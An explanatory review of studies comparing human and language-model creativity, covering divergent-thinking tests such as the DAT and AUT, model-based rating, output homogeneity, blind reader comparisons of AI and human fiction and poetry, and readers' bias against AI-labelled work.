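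Zell and colleagues describe how such praise could turn into a lasting belief. Parents give a child a good opinion of herself, and as she grows up she seeks out friends who share it. Other people rarely correct her, because it is rude to tell someone that her poem is bad. Praise of this kind is probably more common for creative work than for mathematics, where wrong answers are easier to identify.

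This account is plausible, but researchers haven't tested it well. Only one of the articles Zell and colleagues pooled was about children. The preschoolers in the Urbans' study already ranked themselves above the middle, but the researchers did not ask what the children's parents had told them. To find out whether praise causes the belief, researchers would have to follow children from an early age and record what their parents say about their drawings and stories and how good independent judges think the same work is.

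## Creativity tests given to people and to language models

Researchers have compared people with language models mostly by giving them the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) and the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten very different nouns. Models scored higher than most people in some studies, while people scored slightly higher in others. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and people the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

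### Scoring ten nouns

The DAT doesn't need human judges. Software turns each word into a long list of numbers that reflects which other words appear near it in a huge collection of text from the web. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar lists. The similarity between two lists is close to 1 for closely related words and close to 0 for words that have nothing to do with each other. Each pair of words then gets a distance:

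distance = 100 × (1 − similarity)

A person's score is the average distance over all the pairs. Suppose the test asked for only three words, and someone wrote "cat", "dog" and "treaty". With invented but plausible similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 20 |
| cat, treaty | 0.10 | 90 |
| dog, treaty | 0.05 | 95 |

The average is 68.3. If the person had written "gravel" instead of "dog", the three distances might be 85, 90 and 100, for a score of 91.7.

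The real test uses only the first seven valid words, so a misspelling or two does no harm. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) puts most scores between 50 and 100. Seven words make 21 pairs, so a single close pair such as "cat" and "dog" lowers the score by a little over 3 points. That is a lot, because people's scores don't differ much. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.9 and a standard deviation of 6.6 for 26,585 people, so that drop is about half a standard deviation.

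People who score well on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which they list ten unrelated nouns, also tend to do well on the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) and on puzzles that involve finding a word that links two others. These correlations are the main reason to treat the DAT as a creativity test, since a list of unrelated nouns isn't useful in itself.

### Trailing the top half

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared 100,000 people, balanced by age and sex, with a range of language models. The people had found the test's website through news articles, social media or friends, and about 80% lived in the United States. The researchers asked each model for 500 lists.

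OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same as the average person. Both models were released in 2023. GPT-4 did best when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words. Its average score at the raised temperature was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

The researchers also compared a wider set of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025, with the best performers in the human sample. Several models beat the average person, but the top half of people scored higher on average than any model. In *AI more creative than most*, the University of Toronto, where one of the researchers works, reported that models trail highly creative people "by a significant margin".

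It is easy to conclude from this that half of all people beat every model, but the result doesn't show that. The average of the top half is the score of someone well inside the top half, not of someone who only just gets into it. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall one, which is higher than 79% of people:

| Group | Where the group's average falls among all people |
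|---|---|
| Top half | 79th percentile |
| Top quarter | 90th percentile |
| Top tenth | 96th percentile |

GPT-4 at its best setting scored at the 72nd percentile, below the average of the top half of people, which would be at about the 79th percentile if scores followed a bell curve. Real DAT scores have a longer tail at the bottom, so 79 may be slightly off, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure.

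The top half's lead is also partly luck. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues picked the most creative people by their scores on the same test that they then used for the comparison. Some of those people had a good day or happened to think of high-scoring words, so their average would fall if they took the test again, through regression to the mean. If scores from two sittings had a correlation of 0.7, the top half's lead over the average person would shrink from 0.8 standard deviations to 0.56 on the second sitting. That is the 71st percentile, almost exactly where GPT-4 was. Luck has very little effect on GPT-4's average, because it comes from 500 lists.

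A fairer comparison would choose creative people by other evidence, such as published novels or patents, and then give them the DAT. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues think their top scorers probably include writers and editors, but they had no information about people's jobs. They also argue that fears about AI replacing creative professionals are premature because the top human scorers beat the models. The DAT asks for only ten nouns, so it is weak evidence for or against that claim.

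Domanti and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less original than the more creative students and more original than the less creative ones, but this finding has a similar problem. They divided the students by their scores on the same AUT that they gave to GPT-4o in March 2025. Any model close to the human average will score between the two halves, so the finding shows only that GPT-4o was roughly average.

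GPT-4o's lead over the less original half of the students is also doubtful. Its mean score was 1.99 and theirs was 1.97, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The typical student in that half did slightly better than the typical GPT-4o run, with a median of 2.00 against 1.98, but a few students with very low scores lowered their group's mean.

The order is clearer when only each participant's three most original ideas are counted. The less original students scored 2.00, GPT-4o 2.25 and the more original students 2.59. The more original students scored highest even though GPT-4o had the advantage of giving more ideas, about 44 per run compared with 12 and 19 for the two groups of students.

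### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the models changed. In 2022, GPT-3's AUT answers were less original than those of 42 psychology students, but more useful. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) reported in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* that GPT-4 gave more original and more detailed answers than people on the AUT, the DAT and a task that asks for the consequences of unlikely events. This held even after they controlled for the number of ideas.

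The largest study in which people outscored models is *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 under a different title. It covered 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers, and people scored slightly higher on the DAT on average, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). The preprint dates from September 2024, so many of the models are probably from 2024 or earlier.

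The difference between the averages seems to be slight. In HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), two of the researchers put both at about 79. With 9,198 people, a gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant, but it would move a person up by only about one percentile. This hardly contradicts Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, who found several models ahead of the average person and others level or behind. Both studies found that the highest-scoring people beat the models.

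The choice of human sample can matter more than the choice of model. The average person scored about 79 in Wang and colleagues' study and 80.9 in Zhuo and colleagues'. With a standard deviation of 6.6, a model that scored 80 would be at about the 56th percentile in the first sample and the 45th in the second.

A model that matches people's average score may not beat half of them. In Wang and colleagues' study, people's scores ran from about 35 to 95 and the models' from about 70 to 85. People's scores therefore extend much further below their average of 79 than above it. If a few very low scores pull that average below the median, a model with a score of 79 would do worse than most people.

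A model's score also depends on its settings. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the DAT, while Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it beat 72%. Chen and Ding had the model always pick the most probable next word, which gives nearly the same list every time. The 96% therefore rests on little more than one list of words, which could be unusually good.

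Prompts can raise or lower a model's scores. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to vary the etymology of their words, both scored higher. Telling them to use opposites lowered their scores, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning. Wang and colleagues told models to answer as creative geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, and their scores fell. When repeatedly told to be more creative, the models produced what the researchers call "fake solutions".

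### Models released in 2026

Newer models do not always do better on these tests. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored clearly lower than the original.

Zhuo and colleagues gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6. The average for each model family is calculated from the regression coefficients they report. The table leaves out Qwen and Pythia, which include several very small models. The percentiles are calculated on the assumption that human scores follow a bell curve.

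| Models | Released | Average DAT score | Percentile among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 2026 | 83.5 | 65th |
| Mistral 3, four sizes | 2025 | 82.1 | 57th |
| Llama 3 and 3.3 | 2024 | 81.3 | 52nd |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and 5 | 2025–26 | 80.8 | 50th |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 2025–26 | 78.8 | 38th |
| GLM 4.7 Flash, 4.7 and 5.1 | 2025–26 | 77.7 | 32nd |
| Five OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 | 2023–26 | 76.8 | 27th |
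| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 2026 | 75.4 | 20th |

On the DAT, most of these families score at or below the level of the average person, and some of the best-known ones score well below it. Llama 3, from 2024, did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Claude model. The newer models are far more capable on most other tasks, so the DAT doesn't measure general ability in machines.

The ranking should be treated with some caution. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the distances among all ten words, not the first seven, and did not check that every word was meaningful. Odd words tend to be far from other words, so a model that produced more of them would score higher.

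Zhuo and colleagues were mainly interested in model size. Larger models did better on average, by about 1.5 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, and it peaks at around 95 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A curve of this form has to turn down somewhere, so the decline after the peak may not be real. The leveling off seems more reliable, because it appeared at different temperatures and again after the researchers left out the OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose sizes are only estimates.

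One possible reason is that after a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by rewarding helpful and acceptable answers, which may make its choices more predictable. Zhuo and colleagues mention this and two other possibilities, that useful training text is running out and that large models use only some of their parameters for each task. They didn't test any of the three.

### Random words do better

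The DAT has a more basic problem when a machine takes it. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used random words as test answers. Each of the 500 answers was ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature.

They used a newer method of measuring distance, because the standard one tends to exaggerate how far rare words are from other words. The new method alone doesn't explain the result, because Chen and Ding had also found that random words generally scored highest on the DAT, ahead of GPT-4.

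The DAT still has some use for people. A person who has just written "cat" finds it hard not to think of "dog", and the test measures how well they get away from such associations, a skill that seems to go with having unusual ideas. A program that picks words out of a database has no associations to get away from, so its high score isn't a sign of creativity. A language model might be closer to the person or to the program, and we can't tell which from its DAT score.

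Nakajima and colleagues therefore required the ten nouns to relate to a given word as well as differ from one another. Given the word "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash listed nouns including "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The researchers scored the distances among the words as usual, but only for models whose words were closer to the given word than random nouns were.

Smaller, cheaper models generally scored higher than the most advanced ones, which stayed closer to the given word. Nakajima and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training makes large models more appropriate but less creative. The scoring method could also explain the result. Every model passed the relevance check, and after that only the distances among the words counted. A model could therefore score higher by choosing words further from the given word, as long as its list remained more relevant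 than random nouns. For "unity", a list that included "coalition" and "bridge" would score higher than a list of ten political terms, and including "onion" as well would probably raise the score further.

How closely answers must keep to the given word is a matter of judgment. People's answers would help to settle it, but Nakajima and colleagues collected only 99 lists from 11 people. In this sample, people kept less closely to the given word than many of the advanced models did.

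### Linking facts

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard tests are too easy for language models. People get tired because they have to remember their earlier words while searching for new ones, but a model can easily handle a long list. Its training data probably also includes the usual test objects, such as bricks.

CREATE, a creativity test for language models, has 931 questions about connections between real people, genes or chemical compounds. One question is what connects the racing driver Sebastian Vettel with someone who has been Kelly Piquet's partner. A good answer is that Vettel drove for the Toro Rosso team, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner. A model has to find as many good connections as it can.

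A connection scores zero if any link in it is false. Otherwise each link gets a mark from 1 to 5, with higher marks for links that few other people or things share, and the connection gets the lowest of these marks. Being citizens of the same large country, for example, would score very low. Connections that resemble ones the model has already given count for less, so listing ten films with the same co-star would add little.

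GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst and Claude Opus 4.7 also did poorly, though all four are advanced 2026 models. Wadhwa and colleagues think that Gemini left out answers that might have been wrong and that Opus didn't spend long enough on the questions. If so, the ranking partly reflects how readily a model keeps guessing, which matters in brainstorming but isn't quite the same as having good ideas. Adding "be creative" to the instructions made little difference, but asking the same model again for something different helped more.

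CREATE scores match human opinion moderately well. Two of the researchers rated the overall creativity of answers to 105 questions, and their average rating had a correlation of 0.55 with the CREATE score. But CREATE only compares models with each other, so it can't show whether any of them beats a person who knows a lot about motor racing.

### When models are the judges

Researchers can avoid using human judges by measuring distances between words or, as a growing number of studies do, by asking a language model for ratings. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well model ratings work in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*. They had 293 people write 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Three trained people and six models from 2025 or earlier then rated every idea.

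The average of the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the models and the people would agree about which of two randomly chosen ideas was more creative about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had the highest correlation, at 0.52, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 0.41. These correlations are much lower than the 0.81 that Domanti and colleagues cite for an automatic scorer of AUT answers. That system was trained specifically for the job and scored short answers to a familiar task, while Lyu and colleagues used general-purpose chatbots to rate whole proposals.

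People and models also seem to judge creativity by different standards. Lyu and colleagues asked each model to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research found people use, such as novelty, usefulness and whether a product is fashionable. On average, the models rated 17 of the 26 as important. They rated novelty as highly as people do, but gave little weight to an idea's context, such as its brand or market size.

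The difference also appeared in another experiment, in which 1,195 people and the six models rated 15 actual products from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, with or without such background information. The information changed people's ratings significantly but left the models' ratings largely the same.

Ignoring a famous brand isn't necessarily a fault in the models, since a brand doesn't make a kettle more inventive and many researchers would want judges to ignore it. But it is hard to give a single answer to whether people or machines are more creative when a machine's ideas may rank higher or lower depending on who rates them. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of creative texts agreed with one another better than human experts' ratings did, but agreed less well with the experts' ratings.

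### The same good answer many times

The scores discussed so far rate each answer separately. If thousands of people ask the same model for ideas, it also matters whether they all get the same ones.

Language models often repeat the same words from one list to the next. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's word lists included "ocean". GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. People's most common word was "car", in 1.4% of their lists. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 words at random from the human answers and 1,000 from the models' answers. The human sample contained 577 different words, and the models' sample contained only 181.

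This comparison is a little unfair to the models. Each of GPT-4's 500 lists came from a new conversation, so in a sense the researchers compared 100,000 people with one test-taker who has no memory. A person who took the test 500 times and forgot it each time might also keep writing "elephant". But this is also how people use chatbots, since millions of them put similar questions to the same few models. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its lists less repetitive and improved its average score, so a different setting can solve some of the problem.

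Using several models might solve more of the problem if they differed enough. To test whether they do, Patel and colleagues collected answers to ten AUT objects and 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, using 68 models released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, much as the DAT does with single words. The researchers then measured the distance between answers to the same question from different companies' models, comparing only models released around the same time.

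| Task | Average distance, earliest models | Average distance, latest models |
|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.50 | just under 0.40 |
| Everyday open-ended requests | 0.34 | just over 0.32 |

A distance of 0 would mean that two answers had the same meaning. The models' answers have become more alike, noticeably on the AUT and only slightly on ordinary requests. To check that the trend didn't come from one company with many models, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the distance fell every time.

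Patel and colleagues conclude that models are becoming less creative on open-ended tasks. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because two models can give similar answers that are both very original compared with what people write. The AUT result may also have little to do with ideas. The researchers treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so if newer models have settled on the same length and layout, their lists would look more alike even if the ideas were as varied as before. The researchers also asked each question only once per model, and the earliest period includes few models, so the starting point of 0.50 is uncertain.

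Even so, people who take ideas from AI may produce similar work. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment in which some writers could use AI-generated ideas for a short story. Readers judged their stories better and more creative than those of writers who worked alone, but the stories were also more like one another.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) describes an attempt to restore variety by giving a Google model, Gemma 4 31B, a varied set of characters to play while it answers the AUT. The method can be combined with a prompt that asks for more creative answers. It might increase variety even though Wang and colleagues found that playing a genius lowers DAT scores. Ten characters could each give a slightly worse list than the model does by itself and still produce more distinct ideas in total.

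### Two people or one person with AI

Most people who use a chatbot for ideas also have some of their own, so their practical choice is often between working with a machine and working with another person. *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of people had more original ideas than individuals who used AI or internet search tools.

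Two people have an advantage over a person working with a model, even if they don't collaborate, because people's ideas vary more than a model's. Suppose that a person and a model score equally well on average, but that the model's scores vary only a third as much. Two people who work separately and keep the better of their two answers can expect to score 0.56 standard deviations above the average person. A person who does the same with the model can expect to score 0.42 above, so they should still do better than a person alone.

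The advantage could grow with larger groups, but only if their members think differently. In Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026), Brian Uzzi, one of Wang's co-authors, describes giving the DAT to business students. Teams did better on average than both individual students and the chatbot, but a team's score dropped when it relied on the chatbot for words. Uzzi also found that most of the words chatbots give for this task come from a pool of about 850, so several teams asking for words would have received many of the same ones.

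The chatbot helped the students more when they asked it how to approach the test. It suggested choosing ten broad categories, such as science, business and art, and then taking one word from each. According to Uzzi, this raised people's scores sharply. The method works because it stops one word from leading to a related one, and the students still choose the words themselves.

When students could instead edit a list the chatbot had written, most made a few changes and stopped after about a minute, compared with around four minutes on their own lists. These were classroom exercises, and Uzzi gives no scores for them, so they are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Most students had expected the chatbot to beat them, but the class average matched its score almost exactly.

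## Blind comparisons of human and machine writing

Researchers have also compared people and machines on writing that people read for pleasure, by asking readers to judge stories and poems without telling them which ones a machine wrote. Ordinary readers often like the machine's work at least as much as the human work, while readers with literary training have mostly preferred the work of professional writers. The results also depend on who the human writers were, how long the texts were and how the researchers got the model to write. Readers usually think less of a text when they are told a machine wrote it, even if a person did.

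### Expert judges and famous poets

In 2023 the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which was designed for people, to evaluate finished stories. Their version has 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels natural and whether the story avoids clichés. Ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories, some from The New Yorker and the rest written by language models. The New Yorker stories passed 3 to 10 times as many tests as the models' stories did, depending on the model. The researchers also had language models apply the tests, but no model's answers correlated positively with the writers' answers.

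The New Yorker publishes some of the best short fiction in English, so the models of 2023 could have written much worse stories than its authors and still written better ones than the average adult.

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery also compared a model with famous writers, but their judges were not poetry experts. ChatGPT imitated ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. Each of 1,634 people read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing at random. With 16,340 guesses, luck would rarely shift the result by more than a point, so readers must have noticed some difference between the real poems and the imitations but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

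In a second experiment, other readers rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think the imitations were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* quotes a participant who complained that a T. S. Eliot poem "DIDNT MAKE SENSE TO ME OR COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS". Lasky didn't mind that people enjoyed the imitations, and thought there was room even for "robot poets".

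Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink found that people couldn't tell poems by earlier AI models from human ones if a person had first picked out the best AI poems, but could if the researchers picked the AI poems at random. Porter and Machery did not pick out the best poems, and their readers still couldn't tell them from human ones.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran a similar test with fiction in *Bot or not* (Judgment and Decision Making, August 2026). They used six short stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on comparable themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

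Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. This let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of being told who wrote it.

The Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Readers also preferred stories that they thought a person had written, and this belief raised the ratings of ChatGPT's stories by about another 3%. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's stories that were falsely credited to a person. If a human credit raised the ratings of the human stories by about as much, correctly labelled ChatGPT stories would still have scored about 3% higher for quality than correctly labelled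 human ones.

With about 280 readers per story, the experiment measured people's opinions of these six stories quite precisely. It is weaker evidence about human and machine fiction in general, because it included only three stories of each kind. If two of the human stories had scored exactly as well as ChatGPT's and the third had scored 17% lower, the averages would still have differed by 6%. Solving this problem would take more stories rather than more readers.

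Another 905 people took part in two experiments in which they each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. About 40% chose correctly in one experiment and 52% in the other. If the two groups were about the same size, guessing would usually give a figure within five points of 50%. The 52% is therefore no better than guessing, but the 40% is clearly worse, so readers in that experiment tended to mistake ChatGPT's story for the human one.

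Someone who preferred ChatGPT's story might naturally make the mistake of assuming that the better story must be human, as Porter and Machery's readers did with poems. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg similarly suggests that people underestimate AI because they think creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience.

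### Who can spot a machine

Readers who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI did better at picking the human story, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about literature did not. AI stories tend to explain their themes too much and keep to one tidy plot, while human stories have more flashbacks and more characters who make morally ambiguous choices. People who use a chatbot every day have probably seen plenty of its writing, but people who read a lot of novels may never have seen enough AI fiction to learn these differences.

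Practice can make people much better at recognizing AI text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. The majority vote of five of these people was wrong about only one article. Fiction may be harder, but this result suggests that people can recognize AI text.

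Software can also recognize AI writing. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a dispute about the AI detector Pangram. The post cites a 2025 audit by Imas and Jabarian, who found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long texts. Some critics have accused Pangram of bias against African and Caribbean writers. The writer Vauhini Vara tested it on 25 past prizewinning stories from the Caine Prize for African Writing, and it classed all of them as entirely human. Chakrabarty tested it on 187 books by African authors and found only one in which it classed at least 1% of the text as AI.

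A wrong guess can harm an author. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals, or had shops withdraw their books, after people accused them of using AI. The Villanova results suggest that a reader's hunch about a short story is almost no evidence for such an accusation.

### Judges with literary training

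Readers with different training can reach opposite verdicts on the same stories. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) describes a contest in which 60 people and 60 models wrote five-sentence stories that had to include certain words. Readers without expertise rated the models' stories as more creative, as did language models used as judges. Experts' ratings mostly agreed with software measures, which scored the models' stories as less novel and less surprising than the average person's.

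Experts may notice weaknesses that other readers miss, such as a stock ending, because they have read more stories. But their training also teaches them to admire particular kinds of writing, such as stories that leave a lot unsaid. When experts and the public disagree, the public isn't obviously wrong, because most fiction is written for ordinary readers.

In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers with graduate training in creative writing, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. In blind comparisons, 159 expert and lay readers chose between a human passage and an AI one. At first the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples of the author's writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on one author's complete works, which adjusted its parameters to that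 author's style.

The table gives the odds ratios for the expert readers. A ratio of 1 would mean they had no preference. A ratio below 1 means they preferred the human passages, and one above 1 means they preferred the AI's.

| What the experts judged | Models with a prompt | ChatGPT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

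Experts had preferred the human writing to that of the prompted models, but once the models were fine-tuned, they preferred the AI writing, strongly for style and much less strongly for quality. Lay readers, whose opinions of the prompted models had been mixed, also shifted toward the AI.

The researchers attributed much of the change to fine-tuning, which removed the clichés and other habits of AI prose that had put readers off the prompted passages. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Software that does well on ordinary chatbot text may therefore miss text from a model fine-tuned to write differently. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost about $81 per author, not counting the human work of turning raw passages into a publishable novel.

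The experiment tested imitation, which puts the human writers at a disadvantage because a talented novelist with a strong voice may imitate other writers poorly. Imitation is also an odd test of creativity, since the standard definition requires a work to be new. ChatGPT wrote new sentences, but the style readers admired came from the author whose books it was trained on.

Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, asked 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing to rank different endings for 25 Japanese stories. Some of the endings were written by AI and some by people working with it. They concluded that AI narrowed the differences in quality between endings more than it raised their overall quality. This fits the AUT results, in which the models' scores also varied less than people's.

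### Students, novelists and Alberto Moravia

A machine's rank also depends on who the human writers are. Malecki, Messingschlager and Winkler collected 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT, using similar prompts for both, and gave each of 380 readers a story at random. The readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but felt less absorbed in ChatGPT's. With 200 stories, a single good or bad text affects the results less than in the Villanova experiment. But this experiment compared ChatGPT only with students, not with professional writers.

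Popular Reddit stories are another benchmark for amateur writing. When researchers gave GPT-4 the premises of these stories, its versions scored higher than the originals for empathy and narrative complexity.

Professional writers have not always outscored AI. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked readers to rate stories of about 350 words, some by ChatGPT and others by Lawrence and three other fantasy writers, including Robin Hobb. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the top-rated story was by AI, and the AI stories had a higher average rating. The 964 voters were volunteers, so they don't represent readers in general, but fantasy fans had little obvious reason to favor AI.

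The format may have favored the AI. Lawrence (2025) chose very short fiction because he thought it was what AI did best, and warned that a great author of books is not automatically good at it. Hobb is known for long series of novels, in which she has hundreds of pages to make readers care about a character, but here she had only 350 words, or about one page.

In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read one story by the famous Italian novelist Alberto Moravia and two by GPT-4o, without knowing who had written them. The AI stories received slightly higher average ratings, and more readers preferred them. But two of the three stories were by AI, so a reader choosing at random would pick an AI story two times out of three. With only 20 readers and one story by Moravia, the experiment can show little more than that readers don't always recognize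 a great writer's work as better.

All these texts take minutes to read, and the habits of AI fiction may do less harm at that length than over a whole book. A tidy single plot suits a 350-word story but could make a 400-page novel dull. Lawrence wrote in 2025 that an AI-written book he had read was tolerable page by page but awful as a whole, because the AI repeated itself and lost track of the plot. That was one reader's opinion of one book, and models have improved a great deal since then.

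Sales figures provide indirect evidence about longer work. Holloway mentions in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that Chakrabarty studied more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that those with signs of AI writing sold less well than the human-written ones. Readers may like them less, people who use AI to produce books quickly may spend less on covers and advertising, or readers may avoid books they suspect were written by AI. A blind test would rule out the last two explanations, but it would need hundreds of people willing to finish a whole novel.

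The last choice that affects the result is how much effort goes into getting the model to write well. A model's first answer is usually typical of its work. If the quality of its stories follows a bell curve, someone who asks for ten and can recognize the best one will end up, on average, with a story about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical one. That person's taste contributed to the choice, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit if the story wins. Human writers discard drafts too, and a comparison is fairest when both sides can do so.

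### Same text, different author

The Villanova experiment found a label effect, meaning that people judge a work differently when only its stated author changes. The simplest way to measure this effect is to give everyone the same text. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) used stories written by people but told some readers that an AI was the author, so any difference in how absorbed the readers felt had to come from what they believed about the author.

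Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu gave people human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories and varied what they told readers about the author. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu says the study found that people don't like a story they think was written by AI, "whether it was or not".

Other researchers have looked for texts that are not subject to the penalty. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which people, some of whom believed that a person was the author, rated ChatGPT's poems and stories for quality, creativity and enjoyment. The first five experiments varied the text. One, with 1,440 Americans, compared first-person with third-person writing. Others compared poetry with prose, or stories about people with stories about aliens, animals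 and robots. None of these changes consistently reduced the penalty. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* adds that the penalty applied even to work that was only partly by AI, and that it persisted when the researchers took steps to reduce it.

The penalty can be much larger than the 3% at Villanova. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, reports an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin based on *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles. The 556 participants saw two versions of a passage, one by a person and one by AI, and chose the one that better captured a given style. Some saw the true labels and others saw them swapped. The human label raised a text's chance of being chosen by 13.7 percentage points. When Haverals and Martin gave the same task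 to 13 language models, the human label raised that chance by 34.3 points.

The two figures aren't comparable, because a choice between two texts exaggerates small differences. If a reader thinks two passages are almost equally good and the label makes her like one slightly more, her rating moves by a fraction of a point, but in a forced choice she switches from one passage to the other.

People also rate pictures lower when they are labeled as AI-made. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made paintings, randomly labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings labeled "human-created" higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. In the same year Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar reported six experiments with 2,965 people, who valued AI-labeled art less even when they said they couldn't tell it from human art. Seeing AI-labeled pictures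 next to human-labeled ones also made people judge the human-labeled ones more creative.

People may behave differently when spending their own money than when giving ratings. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of more than 650 Americans that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. After reading the first half of the story, people who thought it was by AI called it more predictable and less authentic. Yet they were willing to give up as much of their pay, and as much time, to read the ending as people who thought it was Brown's. Nearly 40% of the participants later said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

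This result suggests that people overstate how much they care whether an author is human, though it has other explanations. People who have read half of a story may pay to find out how it ends even if they think it is mediocre. Someone choosing a book in a shop hasn't started reading it, so the author's name could matter much more. An experiment with 650 people could also miss a penalty as small as 3%.

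### Prejudice or fair credit

Rating the same text lower because of its author looks like prejudice. Il Foglio calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and work behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". But there are at least two ways to defend readers who care about the author.

One explanation is that the author's name is evidence of quality. Suppose Clara's first impression of a story is 7 out of 10. She knows she might be tired or in a bad mood, so she gives that impression a weight of three quarters and gives the remaining quarter to the rating she expected. If she expects 6 from a human author and 5 from a machine, she will rate the story 6.75 under a human name and 6.5 under a machine's. The difference of about 4% is close to the one at Villanova, and Clara has reasoned sensibly. People do the same when they give a difficult poem a second chance because Eliot wrote it.

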